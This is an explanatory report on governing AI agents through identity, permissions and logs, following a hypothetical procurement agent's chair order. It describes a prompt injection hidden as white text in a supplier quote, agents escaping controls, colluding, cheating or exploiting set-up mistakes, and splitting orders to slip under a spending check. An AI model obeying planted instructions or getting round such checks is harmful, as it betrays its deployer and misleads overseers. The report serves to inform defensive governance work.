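# Implementing technical governance proposals for AI agents through identity, permissions and logs

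## AI agents and the path of a single task

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a trip or finding the fault in a program, and the agent searches, reads, fills in forms, runs code or sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional programs. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts directly on outside systems such as a flight booking site. Traditional programs can do this too, but they need exact instructions, while an agent can work from loose ones. Newer US federal documents call agents "SI agents" because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of AI, according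 to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but when an agent places a wrong order, the supplier ships the goods and sends a bill.

An ordinary purchasing script might check the stock of printer paper every night and send a fixed order to a fixed supplier whenever fewer than twenty boxes remain. Anyone who reads its code can list every kind of request it will ever make, but nobody can make such a list for an AI agent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent's model decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, during the task. The paper calls the resulting sequence of steps an execution path and reports paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent may take a different path each time it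 does the same task, so a company has no single behaviour to test before it switches the agent on.

### One order, from instruction to record

A company might have a procurement agent that looks up suppliers, compares their quotes and places orders for employees. Suppose an employee instructs it to order forty office chairs, delivered by the end of the month, for no more than 6,000 euros in total.

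The employee is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The company is also a principal, because the employee is spending its money, and it is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use. A separate firm, the model developer, trained the language model and often runs it on its own servers. Each supplier is a counterparty, a person, service or other agent that the agent deals with. Real arrangements often have more parties, as when a software vendor sells the company a finished agent built on another firm's model, but these are enough to follow an order.

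By giving the instruction, the employee delegates some of their authority to buy things to the agent, limited to chairs and to 6,000 euros. At this point, the limit exists only as text in a chat window. Kaptein and colleagues stress that instructing a model makes bad actions less likely but does not rule them out. The agent can exceed 6,000 euros unless other software checks its purchases against the limit. The employee can watch the conversation and cancel the task, and the company can switch the agent off for everyone.

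Next, the software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, here a supplier search for "office chair". Each such request by the agent to outside software is a tool call. The harness runs the search, sends the results back to the model and prompts it for the next step. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system without such a loop as an agent. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human.

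If the developer hosts the model, every turn of the loop passes through its servers. The developer can see the instruction, the search results and the order that the model proposes, and it can refuse a request or close the company's account. It cannot see anything that the harness does not send back, such as whether the chairs arrive. If the company runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the developer cannot see or refuse any of the requests.

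Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an agent find, connect to and use outside tools, data and services in a consistent format. MCP relies on existing standards such as OAuth to prove identity and pass on rights, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

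Three quotes come back, for 5,600, 5,850 and 6,400 euros. Suppose the most expensive is a PDF with a line of white text on a white background, which a human reader would not notice. The line tells purchasing software to forward all competing quotes to a certain email address. The model receives it in the same stream of text as the employee's instruction and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which text planted in material that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering queries are both part of that agent's job, so neither step is a violation by itself, but the sequence is. The same can happen with the chair order, since a procurement agent has to read quotes and write to suppliers. The two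 honest suppliers cannot see that their prices have leaked, and the company can see it only by looking at the steps together.

Suppose instead that the model ignores the planted line and proposes the offer at 5,600 euros. To place the order, the agent must present a credential to the supplier's system. A credential is data that proves the agent's identity or authority, such as a password, a key or a token (data that one system issues so that another will accept its holder). The supplier's system first authenticates the request by checking who or what is making it. The next step is authorization, which is deciding whether an authenticated party may do what it asks.

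Some common credentials are weak proof of identity. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of August 2026, Fisher and Galluzzo note that a static API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, does not prove identity. Any person or program with a copy of the key can use it, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs.

A credential also has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it covers. The supplier's portal might let a customer browse the catalogue, place orders, change the delivery address and edit payment details. The rule of least privilege is that a party gets only the access its task requires. To buy the chairs, the agent would need only to browse the catalogue and place one order of up to 6,000 euros. The rule is hard to apply here because the employee let the agent decide how to complete the task. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as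 an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need. NIST warns, however, that agents with broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected them to use, and may delete whole datasets in the process.

Access controls can also be too coarse. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that the usual gateways between systems can allow or refuse access to a payments service, but what generally matters is how much money is sent and to whom. Their firm, Aurite AI, builds software that makes these finer checks, so they have a commercial interest in the gap. Their point still seems right, because permission to place orders does not specify which orders an agent may place.

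The company and the supplier each authorize this order, under different rules. The supplier checks whether the customer may order on account and whether the total fits the customer's credit line. It doesn't know about the employee's 6,000-euro limit, so if the agent asked for chairs worth 60,000 euros and the company's credit were good, the supplier would have no reason to refuse. Only the company can apply the employee's limit, and it has to do so before the request leaves its own systems, either with software that tests each proposed action against written rules or by asking a person.

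The harness can pause for such an approval, and the employee sees a summary of the order and clicks yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as useful but narrow, because the employee judges a single action as the agent proposes it. If the agent forwarded the competing quotes ten steps earlier, the employee can't tell that from a sensible-looking order for forty chairs. NIST adds that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

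The supplier's system now holds an order, a credential and a delivery address. The supplier cannot see the employee's instruction, the competing quotes or the model's output, and it may not know that it is dealing with software. It can refuse the order, hold it until it reaches someone at the company by phone, or block the account. Tracing the agent to its source is much harder. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and Ben Chayim, 2026) starts from the fact that outsiders cannot reliably link an agent's harmful behaviour to the account that deployed it, even though the vendor of a hosted model has session logs tied to its customers' accounts. The supplier may have no dealings with that vendor.

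The supplier needs the link because an agent is not a legal entity and so cannot owe the 5,600 euros. Chan and colleagues propose ways to link an agent or its actions to a legal entity, either a person or a corporation. The link could serve as evidence that the agent entered into a contract on behalf of a particular principal. A trusted intermediary could keep the principal's name private and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

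After the order, each system has a log, a record of what it did and when. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a log entry should contain when one agent asks another to do something: the caller's identity, a description of the task, the authorization token, the time and the outcome. The guide's sample format also includes an identifier for the whole task and a pointer to the step that led to the current one. An investigator can use those two fields to join the entries into a trace, a linked record of all the steps an agent took in one task. Without them, the records of the chair order are unconnected. The developer has the model's inputs and outputs, the company has the tool calls (if it kept them), and the supplier has an order with a customer number.

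### When the agent uses somebody else's account

So far the agent has had its own credential, but agents often don't have one. NIST says that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. An employee may give the agent a username and password, which it uses to sign in to the supplier's portal as the employee. Running an agent on an employee's own computer under the employee's user account is similar. The agent may instead use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. The company may have set up the account years ago for a script that reorders printer paper, and other programs may use it as well.

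Suppose four hundred chairs arrive with a bill for 56,000 euros. The supplier's log shows that the employee's account ordered four hundred chairs at 10:42, and the company's own purchasing system shows the same name and time. The employee may have typed an extra zero. The model may have garbled the number, since, as Reid and colleagues note, language models are prone to fabricate answers and to lose track of a task over longer contexts. A line planted in a quote may have changed the quantity, or a stranger may have obtained the password. All of these leave the same entry. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece in FedScoop, makes the same point about government systems, where a log may show that an employee's account opened a system but not whether the employee or an agent did it. With a shared service account, the order could also have come from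 the paper script or any other program that has the password, and the entry may contain no human name.

When an agent acts under a person's credential, its action looks the same in the supplier's log as that person's own. Oswal and Cadeddu write that this is true "in every downstream log", which is a little too strong, because the company might have kept the harness's own record of tool calls and could match one of them to the order at 10:42. But the supplier would then have to take the company's word for it, and the company does not want to pay. Lawyers and security engineers use the term non-repudiation for the property that somebody who took an action cannot later credibly deny it. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as fields that depend on it.

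A borrowed login also gives the agent too much authority. If the employee can approve invoices and read personnel files, so can an agent signed in as the employee, although it only needs to buy chairs. The borrowed login also makes the agent hard to stop. Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, would lock out the employee along with the agent, or halt the paper orders along with the chair orders.

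Service accounts had a poor reputation before AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual faults: developers create long-lived credentials, bury them in configuration, attach standing permissions and never review them. According to the paper, agents make this worse because they choose actions from inputs the developer never saw and can delegate to other agents.

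People do this mainly because it is quick. According to NIST, a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. NIST's description is based on public comments and talks with firms in the field, so it is good evidence that practitioners recognise the problem, but it does not include a count of agents running on borrowed accounts.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes an alternative, using a procurement agent as its example. The agent has its own identity, which lasts for minutes and renews automatically. It also carries a token that names the human principal, the task, the permitted tools and kinds of action, the budget and an expiry. If the supplier's system could read this token, its log would show an order from the company's procurement agent, for this employee, under a limit of 6,000 euros. A check against that limit would have caught the order for four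 hundred chairs. However, an order for the wrong forty chairs would still fit the budget, and an agent that had followed a planted instruction would still present a valid credential.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires establishing "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Oswal and Cadeddu want more, including ways to discover unregistered agents and detect changes to an agent's components. For the order of chairs, the company and the supplier need to know who acted and for whom, whether the action was allowed, and what record remains that both of them can rely on.

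## What governance proposals for agents try to control

Researchers proposed controls for AI agents before many companies were using agents. In December 2023 Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that recommends seven practices. Deployers should check that an agent suits its task, restrict what it may do and require a person's approval for serious actions, and give it cautious default behaviour. Users should be able to follow what the agent is doing, and a second system should monitor it automatically. The agent should be traceable to someone responsible, and someone should always be able to switch it off. Shavit and colleagues listed open questions for each practice and wrote that these would need answers before the practices could become rules.

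*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and others, addresses the narrower problem that governments, companies and the public know little about who uses agents, where and for what. The paper examines three measures. An agent identifier lets a counterparty know that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's activity as it happens, and an activity log records it for later review. With an identifier, the supplier of the four hundred chairs would have known that software placed the order. A log could have shown whether the model garbled the number or followed a planted instruction, but neither the identifier nor the log would have stopped the order.

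### Changing the surroundings instead of the agent

A year later, Chan and colleagues extended their work from making agents visible to shaping what they can do. They use "system-level intervention" for a change to the agent itself, such as training it further, rewriting its prompt or filtering its training data. Agent infrastructure instead changes the agent's surroundings, through technical systems and shared protocols. They compare this distinction to road safety, where training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road.

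The distinction between infrastructure and training matters most to counterparties. A supplier doesn't train its customers' agents and has no good way to check how well they were trained. But it can refuse orders from agents without an ID, or hold large orders until a person confirms them. Browsers already do something similar when they warn users about websites that lack HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to complement better training, not replace it.

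Some of this infrastructure applies to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools, memory and history. Thousands of companies may run purchasing agents on the same model. If an attacker hijacks one agent, suppliers need a way to block it and keep selling to the others.

Chan and colleagues give infrastructure three functions, which they call attribution, interaction and response, and describe nine kinds of it.

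Attribution includes identity binding, which would link the chair order to a legal entity. It also includes certification, in which someone makes a checkable claim about an agent, such as which tools it has, how much it may do without a person, or whether it deletes confidential data after use. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent and can carry these certificates and identities. Unlike an ordinary login token, which works only on one supplier's portal, an agent ID would show that the same agent has been sending odd orders to five suppliers, or that a sub-agent belongs to the agent that created it.

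TRUSTe, later TrustARC, is a discouraging precedent for certifying agents. It issued privacy certificates to websites and claimed to verify their policies, but often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Certifying agents looks even harder, because researchers are still working out how to give meaningful guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. The paper leaves open who should make the claims and how a supplier could confirm that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with.

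Interaction infrastructure shapes an agent's interactions as they happen. An agent channel separates agents' traffic from other traffic, for example through a dedicated interface or block of internet addresses. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, a supplier could close its agent channel and keep its website open to people. Getting agents to use the channel is difficult, so Chan and colleagues suggest letting them make more requests through it than through the human website. They warned in 2025 that there might be little time to get agents to adopt such channels, since agents that could handle ordinary websites would have less reason to switch.

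An oversight layer has a monitor that detects when someone should step in and an interface that lets a person or a trusted program do so. The employee's yes-or-no click on the chair order is a simple version. Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough oversight layers, because a company that profits from agents' transactions may hesitate to help users limit those transactions.

Inter-agent communication needs an addressing system and rules for messages. It would let agents warn each other about security flaws, but it would also let spam and malicious text spread. Commitment devices enforce promises between agents. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the money until both sides deliver. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that pays out when certain conditions hold, works for agents much as it does for people. However, it needs a reliable source of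 data to confirm events outside the blockchain, such as the delivery of goods.

Response infrastructure deals with problems after they occur. An incident reporting system would collect reports from the people and agents on the other side of a transaction, who may notice harm that the developer cannot see. It would need to filter out false reports well, since agents can write convincing ones in large numbers.

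Rollbacks void or undo an action, as a bank does with a fraudulent payment. Chan and colleagues see a moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to prevent a mistake if it is easy to undo and someone else bears the cost. They suggest that users pay for access to rollbacks through insurance premiums or deductibles. Rollbacks can reverse some actions, such as an order for chairs that the supplier can take back unopened, but not others, such as sending competing quotes to a stranger who has already read them.

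Some of these measures depend much more than others on outside adoption. A company can add an oversight layer or a rollback tool to its own agents and benefit immediately, whereas an agent ID is useless until suppliers recognise it. Early choices may also be hard to reverse. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks, lets any network announce a route without proof. This allowed a Pakistani internet provider to accidentally take YouTube down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it in Pakistan, yet networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version.

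These arguments all rest on how systems work and on analogy. They can show without an experiment that a supplier cannot trace an order that carries no link to anyone. Precedents such as card refunds and website certificates also show ways in which a similar scheme for agents could succeed or fail. But a company cannot learn from these arguments how often a monitor would miss a bad order, how many agents would carry IDs voluntarily, or whether employees would read the approval requests. Chan and colleagues did not build or test any of the nine kinds, and they take no position on which should come first.

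### What governments have asked for

In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the initiative on largely commercial grounds, saying that without confidence in agents and common ways to connect them, companies may end up with incompatible systems and adopt agents slowly.

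According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will hold technical meetings, analyse gaps and produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry's standards. The National Science Foundation funds the open-source work, and NIST develops security evaluations for protocol designers and consumers to use. The initiative is a plan for producing specifications, mostly through industry, and does not itself specify what a supplier should check. By October NIST had published ten design tenets for agent identity systems, though Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them.

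US agencies have been more concrete about agents that developers are still training or testing. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include least-privilege access, single-use computing environments, and network access only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

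They also define an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary asked for them. If an agent ordered four hundred chairs because of a hidden instruction in a quote, that alone would not be a control incident. It might count as a cybersecurity incident, since the hidden instruction was an attack on the company's system.

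Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance for deployers almost nine months before the practices appeared, although National Law Review describes the practices as the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and tell users what they need to know. The framework is voluntary, unlike the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

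IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A junior employee without access to the payroll, for example, could not give an agent that access. The rule would still let the procurement agent have all the authority of the employee who uses it, but IMDA separately recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

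IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, so, read literally, the procurement agent would have to wait for approval every time it wrote to a supplier. To keep people from approving by reflex, IMDA suggests short, clear requests and regular audits of how well the approvals work. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain amount.

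In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5, which gives more exact advice on identity and permissions. The January version already called for a unique identity for each agent. Version 1.5 adds that this identity should be cryptographically verifiable, so that other systems can check it mathematically, and should come from a central system that tracks every agent and its permissions. An agent's authority should generally expire after a set time or session, and the agent should not be able to pass it on. IMDA also recommends deterministic limits, which work the same way every time. For example, an organisation should block an agent from calling a forbidden tool instead of telling it in a prompt not to.

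These are properties a good system should have. IMDA does not prescribe an identity format or a protocol for checking identity, and it acknowledges that existing systems have gaps. These systems usually fix scopes in advance, but an agent's needs may change during a task. They also tend to assume a single user, while an agent may act for several people or create further agents.

A case study in version 1.5 describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, scored its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the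 remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

Some of these choices are debatable. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but a stranger who obtains one can read the account before anyone resets the password again. The case study shows that a company can turn IMDA's risk factors into working rules. It doesn't show how well the rules work, because it reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates.

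### Reports on models and limits on money

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) add proposals about AI companies and the financial system. The proposals draw on an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. The workshop also produced a design for pseudonymous agent IDs.

One proposal is the model deployment card, a regular report by an AI company on how its models behave in use. Companies already publish model cards, but these rely mainly on tests before deployment, which can miss rare or hard-to-measure behaviour. Part of a deployment card would describe what customers and their agents do, including misuse, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and how often agents oversell or cheat. The rest would cover the company's own use of its models. It might include how often agents tried to escape their controls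 or collude with each other, and how many employees can access the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest publishing a card after each financial quarter and sharing some figures only with auditors or regulators. They argue that this need not be much work because developers already have most of the data, and that one company's card could pressure others to publish their own.

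They list possible figures but do not define them, so two companies with different ideas of what counts as an escape attempt could report three and three hundred for the same behaviour. The cards would also leave out agents that other people run on downloaded models. Even a complete card would contain only totals, so the supplier of the four hundred chairs could learn from it how often agents go wrong, but nothing about its own order.

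The payment limits address the risk that agents could accumulate large sums faster than regulators can react. A malicious user might tell them to, or future agents might do it on their own. Hadfield and colleagues point out that new payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how transactions are carried out and do not address this accumulation. They suggest compliance checks before agents may transact, limits on the kinds of transaction agents can make, and procedures for freezing accounts with known links to rogue agents.

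The obvious way around such limits is cryptocurrency, which has few barriers to entry, no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues worry that strict rules at banks could push agents towards it. They think extending banks' "know your customer" identity checks across the economy would be onerous. They would rather begin with the models, which developers could train to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. The second option would do little against a malicious user, who could give that instruction.

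Payment limits at an ordinary bank work only if the bank knows that it is dealing with an agent, which a borrowed login would hide. The limits therefore depend on some working form of attribution. Hadfield and colleagues do not say how large the limits should be or how a bank would recognise an agent that does not identify itself.

### How the proposals compare

The table sorts the proposals by four problems: actions that nobody can link to a responsible party, authority beyond what a task needs, harm that goes unnoticed, and harm that nobody can undo. In the last column, "principle" means that a proposal states the result a control should achieve, and "outline" means that it names the parts of a mechanism or the data it would use. None of the proposals is detailed enough for engineers at two companies to separately build systems that work together. The table omits inter-agent communication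 and commitment devices because their main purpose is to help agents cooperate.

The usual way to guard against irreversible harm is to ask a person before the agent acts or to stop the agent. Only Chan and colleagues give much attention to undoing an action.

| Proposal | Unattributable action | Excess authority | Undetected harm | Irreversible harm | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Link to a responsible party | Restricted actions | Automatic monitoring | Human approval, ability to switch off | Principles with open questions |
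| *Visibility into AI Agents* | Agent identifiers | None | Real-time monitoring, activity logs | None | Outline |
| Chan and colleagues | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | Oversight layers, agent channels | Incident reporting | Rollbacks | Outline with research questions |
| NIST's standards initiative | Research on agent identity | Research on authentication | Security evaluations | None | Programme for later standards |
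| US agencies' incident practices | None | Least privilege, approved destinations | Monitored gateway | Rapid blocking or shutdown | Principles with some named controls |
| IMDA's framework | Unique, verifiable identity | Least privilege, no more authority than the user has | Logging and monitoring | Human approval | Principles with practical rules and case studies |
| Hadfield and colleagues: deployment cards | None | None | Regular figures on behaviour in use | None | Outline, without definitions |
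| Hadfield and colleagues: payment limits | None | Limits on transactions | None | Frozen accounts | Principle |

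## Why the proposals often stop at principles

A company that accepted every proposal in the table would still have to decide how much its procurement agent may spend, which software checks the total, and what goes into the log. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall describes a "ladder of concreteness" from aims and principles, through regulation, to technical standards. The closer a proposal gets to technical standards, the more technical detail it needs, and the more help from people who can supply it.

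Bucknall thinks this help has to go both ways. If a government wants to regulate AI models above a certain amount of training computation, engineers can propose several ways of counting it. Policymakers then see which models each method would cover, and may ask the engineers to try again if they meant to cover only a handful. A spending limit for agents would need the same exchange, since somebody has to decide whether a limit of 6,000 euros applies to each order or to a whole day's orders.

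Proposals for agents often stop at principles because some tools are missing, standards bodies avoid prescribing technology, certain norms work poorly as software rules, and some controls work only if other companies adopt them too. Missing tools probably matter less for agents than for other parts of AI policy.

### Rules that presume missing tools

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with what AI research could deliver at the time. The EU document was the AI Act. The American documents were the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese documents were rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other generated content. Reuel and colleagues looked for techniques that would let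 someone comply with requirements on data, computation, models and outputs, or check compliance with them.

Governments often set requirements for AI that no available method could reliably implement. The AI Act expects developers to reduce bias in their datasets, but researchers have no agreed way to measure fairness technically. The EU and the US both required developers to report very large training runs, with the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations, but outsiders had no way to verify that such a run was taking place. The EU, the US and China all wanted developers to assess and reduce risks, but for many risks nobody had written an evaluation. China told recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", but researchers kept showing that users could bypass the safeguards on a model's output.

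Bucknall's favourite example is watermarking, which embeds a mark in a model's output so that software can later recognise it. Policymakers took up the idea while researchers were still unsure whether a mark could survive attempts to remove it, such as rewording a passage of text. Bucknall also doubts that policymakers had decided what the marks were for.

The comparison shows that governments write rules that depend on tools that don't exist. It doesn't show how often, because Reuel and colleagues chose examples to support a position and did not count the requirements that engineers could already meet. It also leaves out agent identity and permissions, where the existing technology is further along. Companies already use OAuth to issue credentials with limited scopes, and comparing the price of forty chairs with 6,000 euros takes no new research.

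More than 30 experts, led by Reuel and Bucknall, later listed the open technical problems in AI governance. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary by the European think tank interface, policymakers lack both information about where to intervene and the tools to do so. The experts treat "operationalization", or turning governance objectives into practical strategies and standards, as a separate research area.

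For agents, some of that translation has since begun. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examined drafts current in September 2026. One of them, AIMS, builds on OAuth and comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under AIMS, a user's confirmation in the agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorization. The employee's click on "yes" would have to lead to a permission from the company's authorization server, which issues credentials.

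The drafts still have gaps. AIMS requires seven fields in every log entry, including the action that the agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A company could meet this minimum with an entry showing that its agent placed an order but not how many chairs it ordered. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, does recommend recording such details in its guidance. NIST's draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems, which would include agents, to future work.

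Legislation has moved more slowly. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. AIMS leaves each deployer to write its own policy and compliance criteria. The engineers at the chair company therefore have most of the parts they need for a spending limit, but no document specifies which limit to set or how to prove that it worked.

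### Standards that name a result

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that standards specify what an organisation should control but deliberately leave out how. Their example is AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's private standard for AI agents. Its control B006 is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". LatticeFlow AI's catalogue of AI controls has a longer version, in which safeguards limit an agent's access and actions to those "consistent with operational context and declared objectives".

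An engineer cannot turn that sentence into code. The employee's declared objective was forty chairs for at most 6,000 euros, but it is unclear whether the operational context lets the agent write to a supplier the company has never used, or accept thirty-eight chairs now and two next month. Two companies could answer these questions in opposite ways and both claim to meet B006.

Joshi and colleagues see the same omission in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued guidance on the risks of models that banks use, with a footnote that explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance also affirms that each bank remains responsible for governing systems the guidance does not cover.

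Standards often stop at principles because a hospital, a bank and a furniture dealer run different software, and a standard that prescribed one mechanism would fit few of them. But leaving the limits open can lead to what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep. They cite an account of financial firms that deploy an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relax its confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds. Eventually the agent has the authority of a high-risk system, which nobody decided to give it, while the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot.

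AIUC-1 as a whole is more specific than B006. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author has joined the consortium behind the standard, AIUC-1 is an operational standard with testable requirements, more than 50 safeguards and quarterly third-party testing. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes a hypothetical case in which a bank's agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The bank would show its configuration for authorising tools, its rate or transaction limits, and its records of tool calls. Human approval is optional. A tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions.

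An auditor using these controls could fail a company whose procurement agent had no spending limit. That makes AIUC-1 considerably more concrete than NIST's framework. Joshi and colleagues are a little unfair to base their case on only AIUC-1's vaguest line, though later in the paper they match several of its other controls to rules for a policy engine they have built. Both sides have an interest here, because AIUC says it sells assurance and a policy engine is more useful if standards leave open how to enforce them.

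Each company still sets its own spending limits. A supplier that saw an AIUC-1 certificate could infer that somebody had examined the agent's controls, but not that this order should not exceed 6,000 euros. AIUC warns that a technology provider's certificate does not show that a bank using the product has configured it properly.

### Norms that software cannot check

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at runtime. The paper offers a five-step method for deciding which parts of a standard can be enforced by software while an agent works.

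The first is to extract an objective from a standard or a company policy, such as "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders". The next is to rewrite it as a control tuple, an ordered list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

| Element | Meaning | In the rule on approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts: a person, an agent or a sub-agent | The procurement agent |
| x | The class of action | Creating a purchase order |
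| r | The protected resource or outside effect | The vendor record |
| φ | The precondition or relevant context | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | The decision: allow, deny, escalate, only log, or rewrite the action | Allow or deny |
| ε | The evidence that the control must produce | A signed record of the decision |
| o | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

The list makes omissions easy to see. For example, B006 specifies an actor and a loose precondition, but not a particular class of action, a decision for borderline cases, evidence or an owner. These missing elements are much of what the standard leaves a company to work out.

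In the third step, Koch rates the objective on six criteria. An objective suits enforcement at runtime if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action takes effect, because a later review would come too late;
- software can observe the relevant facts before the action;
- someone can write the rule precisely;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
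- the outcome leaves clear evidence that an investigator can attribute to someone.

The criteria can conflict. A supplier may take back unopened chairs, so a bad order is fairly easy to undo, which counts against a runtime check, but the other criteria still favour one. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives no weights, so a team has to use its own judgment when an objective meets four of them and fails two.

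The fourth step assigns the objective to one or more layers. The governance layer sets owners, thresholds and exceptions. At design time, engineers decide which tools and credentials the agent gets. Runtime controls check or block its actions, and the assurance layer covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default. In the last step, the company names the evidence and the owner for each control, as the tuple requires.

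Koch applies the method to a procurement agent with five requirements.

| Requirement | Enforceable at runtime | Where the control belongs | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Restricted vendor directory at design time; check of the vendor's ID before each order | Signed record of the lookup, decision and order |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 require human approval | High | Threshold check and approval gate at runtime | Approval token, requester's identity, time, permanent approval log |
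| The agent may access only systems necessary for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials at design time; authorization of specific tools at runtime | Issued scopes, logs of access and refusals |
| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, human review of exceptions | Periodic audit report, explanation template, register of exceptions |
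| All state-changing actions must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging at runtime; storage and replay afterwards | Trace with actor, tool calls, inputs, results and policy decisions |

The 5,000-euro limit is easy to turn into a software check. The order total is available before the order is sent, so the software only has to compare two numbers, and the chair offer at 5,600 euros would wait for a person. The amount is Koch's own example and doesn't come from a standard. An agent could still split the chairs into two orders of 2,800 euros each and never trigger the check. A better rule would add up related orders, which requires a record of what the agent has already ordered.

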